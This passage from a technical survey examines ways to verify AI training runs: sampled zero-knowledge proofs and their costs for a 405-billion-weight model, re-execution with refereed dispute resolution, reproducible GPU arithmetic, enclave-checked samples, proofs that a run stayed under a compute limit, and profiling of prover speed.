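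Training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit integer sums would also make Freivalds' check usable again, because integer addition is exact. Current GPUs support this arithmetic, but no frontier developer uses it for a whole pre-training run.

### How much a sample can detect

Without a shortcut, the program recomputes individual entries. If a trainer has altered a fraction f of a table, k random samples all miss the alterations with probability (1 − f)^k. The design uses 4,605 samples for each matrix product:

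| Share of entries altered | Chance that 4,605 samples miss every one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10^−20 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One entry in 33.6 million | 99.99% |

If only 0.1 per cent of steps were altered, the auditor would need ten times as many samples, at ten times the cost, to bring the chance of missing every altered step back down to 10^−20.

A trainer who wants to save computing time, for instance by using an approximation, would normally change most of the entries, so sampling would catch this easily. Targeted changes are harder to catch, and changing even 0.01 per cent of a 16,384 by 16,384 weight matrix would alter about 27,000 weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a change could still be useful to a dishonest trainer.

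The auditor also samples the steps. If the trainer has altered 1 per cent of the steps, a random sample of 1,000 has a one in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, a sample of the same size has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this level of assurance as suitable for detecting widespread cheating. Systems that prove every step have no comparable gap, because a single false step makes the whole proof fail.

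### The cost for Llama 3.1 405B

The estimates use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers. One of the matrix products in each layer, the query projection, multiplies 2,048 tokens by a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix. Checking one entry of its output takes 16,384 multiply-adds. Checking one entry of the gradient for the inputs takes another 16,384, and one entry of the gradient for the weights takes 2,048, one per token, for a total of 34,816. With 90 constraints per multiply-add and 4,605 samples, the query projection needs 14 billion constraints.

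The other six weight matrices, the attention mechanism and the activation function bring the total for a layer to 210 billion constraints, and all the layers together need 2.6 × 10^13. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours to prove the step. The assumption may be cautious, since Nova reached the same rate on a 16-core server, but the work per constraint varies between proof systems.

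The design checks attention less thoroughly than the rest of the computation. Modern GPU programs compute attention scores without writing them to main memory, so the trainer cannot hash them, and the checker has to recompute them for each sampled output. To limit this work, the design samples only 500 entries of each attention output. If 1 per cent of the entries were altered, the probability of missing it would be about 1 in 150, compared with 10^−20 for the ordinary matrix products.

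Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the step requires 5.5 × 10^18 constraints without sampling, which would take about 170 years to prove on the same GPUs. Their matrix sizes, however, give a total of 2.2 × 10^17, or seven years. Sampling therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 8,500, not the 82,000 they report. Proving every entry of every step is impractical either way.

Even a sampled proof takes far longer than the step it covers. At 400 trillion operations per second each, a realistic speed for an H100 (a data-centre GPU), the 1,024 GPUs would train on 2,048 tokens in about 12 milliseconds. The seven-hour proof takes two million times as long, which is four times the overhead Baker and colleagues estimated. The total stays low only because the trainer proves such a small part of the run.

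Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix of checks for a run of 100,000 steps, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost per proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 min | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

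The total is $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. Recursive composition can merge the parts of each proof into about 200 kilobytes.

This mix is much weaker than the sample of 1,000 full steps, which would cost $14 million. The mix would still catch a trainer who used a low-compute approximation for every matrix product in 1 per cent of the steps, because about 100 of the 10,000 small checks would fall on those steps. If the trainer instead altered only one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products in each of those steps, and the auditor picked the checks at random, the whole mix would catch this about one time in six.

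### The cost of making training repeatable

When an auditor asks about a step, the trainer has to reproduce exactly the numbers it hashed during the run. Ordinary GPU training does not allow this, because many threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, and the rounding changes with the order. The trainer must therefore use slower versions of these operations that add in a fixed order.

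This is the largest cost in the design, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured it. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a single machine with eight H100s:

| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

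Nearly all the extra time comes from the backward pass of attention. On its own, this operation takes 23 to 82 per cent longer when made repeatable, and the slowdown grows with sequence length.

Hashing adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 per cent assuming an optimised GPU program, or 1.6 to 3.3 per cent with a simpler one. The proofs add 0.33 per cent, and storage adds less than 0.1 per cent. These overheads make up the overall estimate of 2 to 10 per cent.

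The total leaves out a slowdown that matters for larger models. The tests split the model's data across GPUs, but trainers of very large models also split individual matrix products (tensor parallelism). The GPUs must then add up their partial results in every layer. For large messages, the fast way to do this inside a machine is not repeatable, and the repeatable settings lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say even the better setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the step time, though they expect a smaller effect where communication overlaps with computation. In the worst case, the total would be close to 20 per cent. They propose a custom program to remove this slowdown but have not built it.

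An existing fine-tuning system by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, cited by Xia and colleagues, has a higher overhead. It commits to the values at block boundaries and later re-executes sampled blocks in trusted hardware. This adds 11 to 36 per cent to training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

### Where the estimate is too low

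Apart from the cost of repeatable training, the main figures are calculations for a system that nobody has built, and some rest on assumptions that a real run would not meet.

The most important assumption is the batch size. The seven-hour figure is for a step on 2,048 tokens, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also put the whole run at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens for a model of this size. Over 100,000 steps, each step would process 160 million tokens, and even over a million steps, each would process 16 million.

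The number of tokens in the batch hardly affects how many constraints it takes to check a layer's output, because each output depends on one token's inputs or, in attention, on one sequence. But each entry of the weight gradient is a sum of products, one for every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, checking the weight gradients at the same sampling rate takes about 5.9 × 10^15 constraints, more than 200 times the number budgeted for the whole step. The proof would take over two months on 1,024 GPUs and cost $3.3 million, so ten such proofs would use a third of the training budget.

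An auditor could avoid most of this work by checking the gradient from one group of 2,048 tokens and checking that the trainer added the groups' gradients correctly. The auditor might be able to get the necessary commitments from network records, because machines exchange partial gradients at every step. Each proof would be practical to compute again, but it would cover only one of about 7,800 groups in the step.

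The budget also seems to omit most of the work of opening the inputs. To recompute one entry of the query projection, the program needs 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights, and must check them all against the published hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for six openings per sample, at 1,500 constraints each. Opening every value separately would take 49 million constraints, 33 times as many as the multiply-adds need.

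A trainer could reduce this by hashing each row of a table as a unit, as the paper's small worked example does. But the backward pass reads the same tables by column, so the trainer would have to hash each table both ways and prove that the two sets of hashes come from the same numbers.

Storage is another difficulty. One copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes, and the estimate covers a rolling window of 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. If the auditor reveals the seed only at the end, the trainer must be able to reproduce any step of the run. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, not counting Adam's running averages. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from them, or the auditor could use a new seed for each window. The calculated detection rates do not directly apply to separate windows, which need their own security analysis.

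Hardware faults can make an honest trainer fail a check. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. Up to 1 per cent of the run's 100,000 steps could therefore contain values that the trainer cannot reproduce. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would sometimes reject an honest run, but tolerating mismatches would give a dishonest trainer an excuse. Researchers would need a statistical test to tell random faults from deliberate changes.

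Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the greatest technical risk. Kaizen proved backpropagation in zero knowledge for 10 million weights, using fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' statement at one point that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million or more weights is therefore true only for floating-point arithmetic. The backward pass itself is no obstacle, but the fixed-point proofs rely on exact sumchecks, which floating-point rounding rules out.

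### Proving a limit on computing power

The design is more convincing for a narrower claim, that a run stayed below a declared limit on computation. The trainer commits to the limit before the run, and each proof updates a running total and confirms that it is still below the limit. Some laws use such thresholds, including the European Union's AI Act, which sets one at 10^25 operations for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

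A trainer could break the limit in several ways, and most of them leave large traces:

- **A larger model.** Extra width changes the shape of the weight tables, so openings no longer match the declared design. With extra layers, the gradient at the last declared layer is wrong.
- **More training steps.** The network device counts more rounds of communication than the trainer has declared.
- **More data.** If the trainer used twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps contain undeclared examples. Seven random checks of the inputs then detect the cheating with 99 per cent probability. For 10 per cent more data, the auditor needs 49 checks.

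Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all these checks together would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

Proofs of sampled steps depend heavily on the network device, which would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second and which the auditor would have to trust. There is no standard way to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model, because the communication software's data format depends on its settings. The device also can't observe traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's numbers as they pass through the network.

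The proofs also cover only the cluster that the auditor is watching. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computation from finding undeclared computation, including hidden data centres. A trainer who moved part of the run to an undeclared cluster would break the limit without affecting the proofs. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, satellite images and whistleblower programmes for finding such sites.

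Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) is a funding application from one of the proposal's three authors. Its first goal is to prove limits on the computation used in pre-training. The applicant thinks that if the project fails, the most likely reason will be that every protocol it finds is either too expensive or open to attack.

### Models and training methods that the design leaves out

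The protocol covers pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. To cover these models, the trainer would have to commit to every routing decision and prove that the router scored the chosen experts highest. The pattern of network messages would also depend on the data, which would make it harder to match the messages to the model's numbers.

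Reinforcement learning, which trainers commonly apply after pre-training, raises another problem because the model produces its own training examples. The proof would have to show that the committed model generated each answer from a committed random seed, and that the trainer scored the answer by the declared rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers. If another trained model scores them, the trainer must also prove how that model was made.

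The paper acknowledges that the strongest models rely increasingly on both methods. The design also excludes runs spread over several data centres. The paper lists thirteen open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

The research institute MIRI is more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that also uses network taps and random samples from records committed in advance. MIRI tentatively prefers to evaluate the samples on machines with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

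## Re-running training and settling disputes

A buyer who doubts a trainer can pay someone else to repeat the training and compare the results. This roughly doubles the computation, whereas a cryptographic proof often multiplies it by hundreds or thousands. If the two results differ, someone has to decide who is wrong, preferably without training the model a third time.

### Finding the disputed step

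Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed refereed delegation, a way to settle disputes over the results of ordinary programs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies a later version, designed for blockchains, to model training. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes into a tree whose root depends on every hash. An auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the roots match, the auditor accepts the model.

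Suppose the roots differ after a run of 1,024 steps, with a hash for every step, because the trainer cheated at step 700. Both parties started from the same weights, so they agree at step 0 and disagree at step 1,024. They compare hashes halfway between, and keep halving the interval:

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 512 to 768 |
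| 3 | 640 | same | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 699 to 700 |

After ten rounds, the parties agree on the weights after step 699 and disagree on those after step 700. A referee loads the agreed weights, recomputes step 700 and checks whose hash matches the result. A run of a million steps would need only 20 rounds. A trainer who refuses to answer within the time limit fails the audit.

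### Why honest runs disagree

The search works only if two honest parties get exactly the same numbers, and on different GPUs they usually don't. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Multiplying the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) entry by entry and adding the products should give 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, while an NVIDIA L40S returns 0. Both chips are working as designed, but they add and round differently. The search would therefore lead to a party being blamed for a step at which nobody cheated.

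Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the auditor compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after every layer. Results from their GPUs differ only in the last digits, so rounding nearly always removes the difference. It fails when a value lies almost halfway between two possible results. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded this value down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too.

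But the auditor can't copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. The trainer reaches 2 by rounding down, but an auditor who rounded down would get 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks the others "ignore".

With this method, every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types produced identical weights throughout training:

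| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | training from scratch on CIFAR-10 | fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Rounding record per step | 91–105 MB | 18–22 MB |
| Recorded directions the auditor needed per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The ResNet-50 run made 100 passes over the data, or 78,200 steps, so its rounding record would take up at least 7 terabytes. The auditor used almost none of it, but the trainer can't predict which values will round differently on another GPU.

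Srivastava and colleagues report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. These ratios probably leave out the slowdown from switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which is at least 32 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on the GPUs they used. They report that the trainer took 11 seconds for GPT-2, apparently for one step on 512 tokens. Such a step takes about 180 billion multiplications, which these GPUs can do in a few hundredths of a second at 32 bits. The prototype may therefore be more than a hundred times slower than ordinary training.

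Auditing by re-running training is still much faster than generating a proof. For VGG-11 with a batch size of 16, Srivastava and colleagues report 6 seconds per step for training and auditing, compared with 15 minutes for Kaizen's proof.

The rounding record also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom, because a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor will follow the record. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

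### Fixing the order of operations

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid rounding records by making every GPU do its additions in the same order. In their library, RepOps, a GPU can compute the entries of a matrix product in any order but must add up the terms of each entry in a fixed sequence. The slowdown depends on the model and the GPU:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
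| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama (8 billion weights) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two trainers, each using 67 per cent more resources than an ordinary run, together use about 3.3 times the resources of one ordinary run. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

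Verde also reduces the work needed to settle disputes. Hashing Llama-8B's weights and optimiser averages takes about 15 seconds on a CPU, so doing it after every step would be slow. The trainers instead save perhaps 20 checkpoints over the whole run. If they disagree, they repeat only the stretch between two checkpoints, save 20 more within it, and continue until they reach a single step. This repeats less than 6 per cent of the training. Using 100 checkpoints per level reduces that to about 1 per cent, but storing the weights alone then takes a few terabytes.

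The trainers then narrow the dispute to one operation within the step. In the small layer from the first section, they might agree on the error signals G, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and on the inputs X, with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2). One trainer says the bottom row of the weight gradient is (4, 2), and the other says it is (4, 3). The referee only has to multiply G by the transpose of X to see that the first trainer is right. For a large model, Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee's work takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client could act as referee.

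In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended RepOps to a much larger run. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. Anyone can repeat a step on one device, including a CPU or an Apple computer, and should get the same result to the last bit. The data, code and checkpoints are public.

The slowdown was larger than the earlier tests suggest. An optimised 16-bit PyTorch program was 5.2 times as fast on the same 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times as fast on eight. This is a better baseline than 32-bit training because developers normally train large models in 16-bit formats. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic to limit the slowdown. When they used reproducible 16-bit arithmetic instead, the PyTorch program was 12.2 times as fast on eight GPUs.

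At the measured speed, one H100 needs about 15 minutes to repeat a training step, so auditing all 85,000 steps would take it about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. They publish the weights only every 100 steps, so someone checking a step just before a checkpoint may have to repeat up to 99 others first, which takes about a day.

*Hawkeye* could remove the trainer's slowdown. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add and round, and reproduced their results exactly on a CPU. The trainer can keep its usual fast programs, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. So far the method has been shown only for matrix products. To check a complete training run, an auditor would also need to reproduce the other operations and the order in which GPUs combine their results.

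### Checking samples in trusted hardware

A company that sells fine-tuning of a secret model won't give the weights to an auditor. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the checks inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Training inside the enclave would be impractical, because even a small vision model took 31 times as long and larger language models did not fit in its memory.

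AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave to recompute only a sample of blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. It hashes the activations and gradients at each block's first and last layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the block's start and end. The client picks the blocks to check at random, and the enclave reports only whether the results match, so the weights stay secret.

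| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (vision) | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 s |

Larger blocks reduce the training overhead but take longer to check. All the figures above are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the overhead for Llama at one block size rises from 21 to 33 per cent. With LoRA, the overhead is 13 to 17 per cent for the two language models.

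The Llama run has 128 blocks when each block covers four layers and eight steps. Checking them all would take one enclave 1.7 hours, while the training takes 76 seconds. Checking seven randomly chosen blocks takes under six minutes and gives an 87 per cent chance of exposing a provider who skipped a quarter of the steps. Narrower tampering is harder to catch. If the provider alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, the client has to check half the blocks for a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

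The enclave runs on a CPU, so its results match the GPU's only approximately. In Jin and colleagues' tests, planting a backdoor required weight changes far larger than the rounding error. But approximate matching is riskier for inference, where they found 16-bit rounding errors could hide harmful changes to activations. Cankaya (2026) warns in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a provider could also use the tolerance for rounding error to conceal unreported computation.

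The same division of labour can enforce differential privacy. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a GPU computes the gradients and an enclave checks only some of them. The enclave adds all the noise and updates the weights itself, so the trainer can't leave the noise out.

A client who is allowed to see the data and weights does not need an enclave. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) had an auditor repeat selected stretches of LoRA fine-tuning on matching hardware. All 2,100 repeated steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, matched exactly. The researchers also used the provider's reported losses and update sizes to choose which steps to check. This cut the audit time by 49 to 67 per cent when the provider had used too high a learning rate, but lengthened it by 38 per cent when the provider had skipped updates, which did not stand out in the reports. The savings are optimistic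 because the researchers set the sample sizes using the known positions of the false steps.

### What the buyer gives up

These methods cost less than a proof because they offer weaker guarantees:

| | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Full repetition with a referee | Samples checked in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the data and weights | the trainer | the trainer and every auditor | the trainer and the enclave |
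| What the buyer must trust | cryptographic assumptions | at least one honest auditor | the chip's maker and the enclave's security |
| Chance of missing a false step | negligible | none, if an honest auditor repeats the run | depends on the sample |
| What an outsider can check later | the whole claim, from the proof | a particular false step, but not that the whole run was honest | the enclave's signed report on the sample |

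When a referee finds a false step, anyone with the disputed data can confirm the verdict by recomputing that step. But when two parties report the same result, an outsider can't tell whether they trained honestly or agreed on a false answer. Arun and colleagues add that auditors need to be paid and shouldn't depend on the same data centre, because one fault there could affect them all.

This exchange is often acceptable to a company that outsources the fine-tuning of an open model. The company already owns the data and will receive the weights, so the auditor is the only additional party that sees them. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing providers audit each other. For a public model such as OPEN-1B, an audit reveals nothing new. A customer of a closed model can use the enclave method if it trusts the chip's maker and is willing to rely on a sample.

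A national regulator could also rely on re-running training if the law lets it inspect data and weights in confidence. It could act as the honest auditor itself or hire one, so it wouldn't need a certificate that convinces everyone. Repeating every frontier run would be too expensive, so it would have to check samples.

MIRI doubts that rival governments would accept commercial enclaves, since a chip company may be unable to resist its own government or a foreign one. MIRI's proposed design keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility, repeats each sampled computation on several machines from different suppliers, and uses guards and sensors to detect tampering. MIRI expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Repeating the full training run would far exceed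 that limit.

This trade-off is unacceptable when a trainer has to convince people who don't trust any common auditor or chip maker, and can't show them the data. For example, a hospital group that wants to prove to the public how it trained a model on patient records needs a zero-knowledge proof, even if that restricts it to a much smaller model.

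## Prover costs side by side and the limit of each system

No two of these provers have run the same training job, so a comparison must draw on separate publications. An asterisk in the table's overhead column marks a rough ratio calculated from the number of multiplications and a typical speed for the hardware. Halo has no row because its paper gave no proving times.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Hardware | Proving time | Overhead | Grows with number of steps? | Runs out first |
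|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (Halo 2) | every step | 3.5 million weights | server CPU | 48–328 s per image | thousands* | yes | time |
| ZKTorch | inference only | 7 billion | server CPU, 4 TB of memory | 44 min per token | – | – | memory |
| Garg and colleagues' proof | a whole run | logistic regression, 1,024 weights | CPU | about 70 min per run | thousands* | yes | proof size |
| zkDL | every step | 10 million | A100 GPU | under 1 s per step | up to 1,000* | yes | GPU memory |
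| Kaizen | every step, recursively | 10 million | probably CPU | 15 min per step | at least 900* | yes | time |
| VeriDP | privacy steps | 11 million | one laptop core | 4.3 min per batch of 32 | 92–143 on tiny networks | yes | memory |
| VeriLoRA | every adapter step | 13 billion | A100, 80 GB | 327 s per step | 110–11,100 | yes | GPU memory |
| Optimum vicinity | closeness to the optimum | logistic regression, 121 features | two 16-core servers | up to 4.9 h | 150* | no | communication |
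| zkLLMPoT | a test result | 13 billion | A100, 40 GB | 131 s per 512 tokens | up to 13,000* | no | time, mainly for softmax |
| Sampled steps | a random sample | 405 billion, calculated | 1,024 GPUs | 7 h per full step | 2 million* | only if the sample does | proving budget |
| OPEN-1B (re-execution) | no proof; auditors repeat steps | 1.6 billion | 48 H100 GPUs | 15 min to repeat a step on one H100 | training 5.2 times slower | yes | auditors' computing time |

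### Which rows are comparable

Only a few pairs of systems are similar enough to compare. VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT both build on zkLLM's GPU code and ran on A100s, so their prover costs differ mostly because they prove different things. zkDL used the same type of GPU and, like them, relies on sumcheck and elliptic-curve commitments, but its network was about a thousand times smaller. zkDL and Kaizen were tested on the same images with networks of similar size, but Kaizen apparently ran without a GPU.

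The other rows differ too much to compare directly. VeriDP's default field is too small for a published proof, and its timings seem to cover only part of each step. The sampled design's times are calculated rather than measured, and it covers floating-point training, unlike the other proofs. Re-execution gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

Confusion over units can distort a comparison even more than differences in hardware. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens and 986 seconds to commit to the weights, which the prover does only once. One pass over a finished text gives the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can cover a whole 2,000-token answer, and the two steps together take about half an hour. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, repeats an estimate of 18 days for the proof plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate mistakenly counts the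 full proving and commitment times once per token.

### A thousand training steps

A simple yardstick is the time to prove 1,000 training steps, with each system at its own scale:

| | Time for 1,000 steps | Data in those steps | Multiplications covered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, 10 million weights | under 17 minutes | 64,000 images | at least 1.9 billion |
| Kaizen, 10 million | about 10 days | 16,000 images | 8 million |
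| VeriLoRA, 7 billion | about 70 hours | 2 million tokens | about 110 billion |
| Full steps of the sampled design, 405 billion | about 300 days on 1,024 GPUs | 2 million tokens | 96 million per GPU |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the zkDL proofs would cost less than a dollar, VeriLoRA's about $140 and the full-step proofs $14 million.

The last column gives the number of multiplications in an ordinary step divided by the proving time, which partly corrects for the different sizes. This rate still favours large matrices, where sumcheck saves the most work. VeriLoRA passes 2,048 tokens through each matrix at once and zkDL only 64 images, so part of VeriLoRA's lead comes from the workload. VeriLoRA's timings may also cover only one of the 32 layers, in which case its rate drops to 3.4 billion, close to zkDL's.

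The full-step proofs cannot use sumcheck, so their rate is low for GPUs even though they check only a sample of the entries in each table.

### The price of a frontier run

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and has 100,000 steps, so each step costs $1,000. If the prover pays the same price for hardware, and machines can share the work perfectly, the overhead translates directly into money:

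| Overhead | Proof of the whole run | Steps that a $10 million proving budget covers | Chance of catching a trainer who altered 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5 billion | 200 | 87% |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | $1 trillion | 1 | 1% |

At an overhead of 1,000, the cluster that trained the model in 100 days would need 274 years to prove the run, which no trainer will pay for. Even an overhead of 1 would double the bill, so proving every step will remain expensive for frontier models however good the provers become. A lower overhead matters more when the trainer proves only a sample of the steps. Cutting it from 1,000 to 50 would let the same budget cover 20 times as many steps, enough to usually catch cheating that the smaller sample would usually miss.

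### Where the proving time goes

In a November 2026 study, Xia and colleagues profiled six public provers to find out what a faster prover would need to speed up. They ran zkLLM, VeriLoRA, VeriDP, ZKTorch, DeepProve (a newer inference prover) and Expander (a general GKR prover), each at a fixed version of its code. They sorted the running time into eight categories, including witness generation, sumcheck, lookups, commitment, opening and data movement. They ran most configurations three times after one warm-up run and reported the median. They also timed seven basic operations in isolation.

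The provers differ in field and security level, so the study compares the share of time that each category of work takes, not the totals. This is sensible, but a category's share can fall just because another part of the program is badly written. For DeepProve on a GPU, the timers could not separate some lookups from the sumchecks around them, which left 45 to 63 per cent of the time in a mixed category.

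No single operation took the most time in all six systems. Expander spent 80 to 85 per cent of its time on sumchecks when proving one transformer block, while ZKTorch spent more than half on commitments. The slowest operation can also change within one system. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, at 36 per cent, but at 2,048 tokens witness generation took 44 per cent and openings about 26.

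Expander can switch between commitment schemes, so Xia and colleagues used it to test how much the scheme matters:

| Commitment in Expander | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve (Hyrax or KZG) | 13.5–14.2 s | 5.8–6.1 s | 0.90–0.96 MB |
| Hash-based (Orion) | 9.3 s | 2.4 s | 6.56 MB |

The hash-based version's proof was seven times as long, while its proving time was only a third lower. Most of the speedup probably didn't come from the commitment scheme, because committing and opening took at most 5.5 per cent of the time under any of the schemes. The hash-based version also used a 31-bit prime instead of a 254-bit one, which speeds up the sumchecks. The choice of commitment scheme could matter much more for a prover like ZKTorch, which spends most of its time on commitments.

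Memory limited the provers more than data movement did, which took at most 8 per cent of proving time where the study measured it. DeepProve ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU while committing to a model with only 270 million weights, because the model's vocabulary table was so large. It ran on an 80-gigabyte GPU, but its use of the host computer's memory grew from 60 gigabytes at 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes at 1,024. A 7-billion-weight model failed in every configuration, in some cases because of a software defect rather than a lack of memory.

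### What faster hardware can do

When proving time is spread over several operations, speeding up one of them has a limited effect. Openings take 26 per cent of VeriLoRA's 253-second step at 2,048 tokens. A chip that did openings ten times faster would reduce the step to 194 seconds, and 1,000 steps from 70 hours to 54. Even if openings took no time, the step would still take 187 seconds.

In published accelerators, too, speeding up one part of the prover speeds up the whole proof by much less. Chimera, one of the twenty designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, made the sumcheck part about eight times faster on a GPU, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A design for reconfigurable chips sped up one commitment scheme by a factor of up to 264, but a complete proof system by a factor of only 3.85.

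Software changes can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that each looked like an improvement, but together they only cut the proving time for one layer from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover loaded between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and avoiding the disk saved 1.3. A different MSM method added 1.3 seconds because many of the sums were too small to benefit, and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2.

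Designs that speed up the whole prover do better. On average, NoCap, a dedicated chip design, was 586 times as fast as a 32-core CPU, and zkSpeed, another chip, was 801 times as fast. Both comparisons are with CPUs, though, and GPUs are already much faster than CPUs. PipeSC, a sumcheck chip, was up to 2,756 times as fast as CPU software but only five times as fast as an earlier GPU system.

Neither NoCap nor zkSpeed has a reported test on a neural network. Only three of the twenty designs do, all on convolutional networks, and none of the twenty focuses on lookups, which language models need in large numbers. A dedicated chip may also be out of date before it ships, since provers have moved in just a few years from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones and from elliptic curves to hashes.

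Tensor cores avoid that risk, because AI companies already own them and can reprogram them. To use them, a prover has to split each field element into smaller pieces. A 31-bit number splits into four 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers takes 16 small products and then a reduction modulo the prime. TensorZKP, which rewrites sumcheck and the encoding step of commitments as matrix products, ran 36 times as fast as a prover on a GPU's ordinary units.

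That result is the best reason to expect large speedups from existing hardware. VeriLoRA could not adopt the method without a redesign, because its commitments use elliptic curves. If a redesigned version were 36 times faster, proving one step would take 7 seconds and proving 1,000 steps about two hours. The redesigned version would still have to fit into the same GPU memory.

### What recent inference provers have achieved

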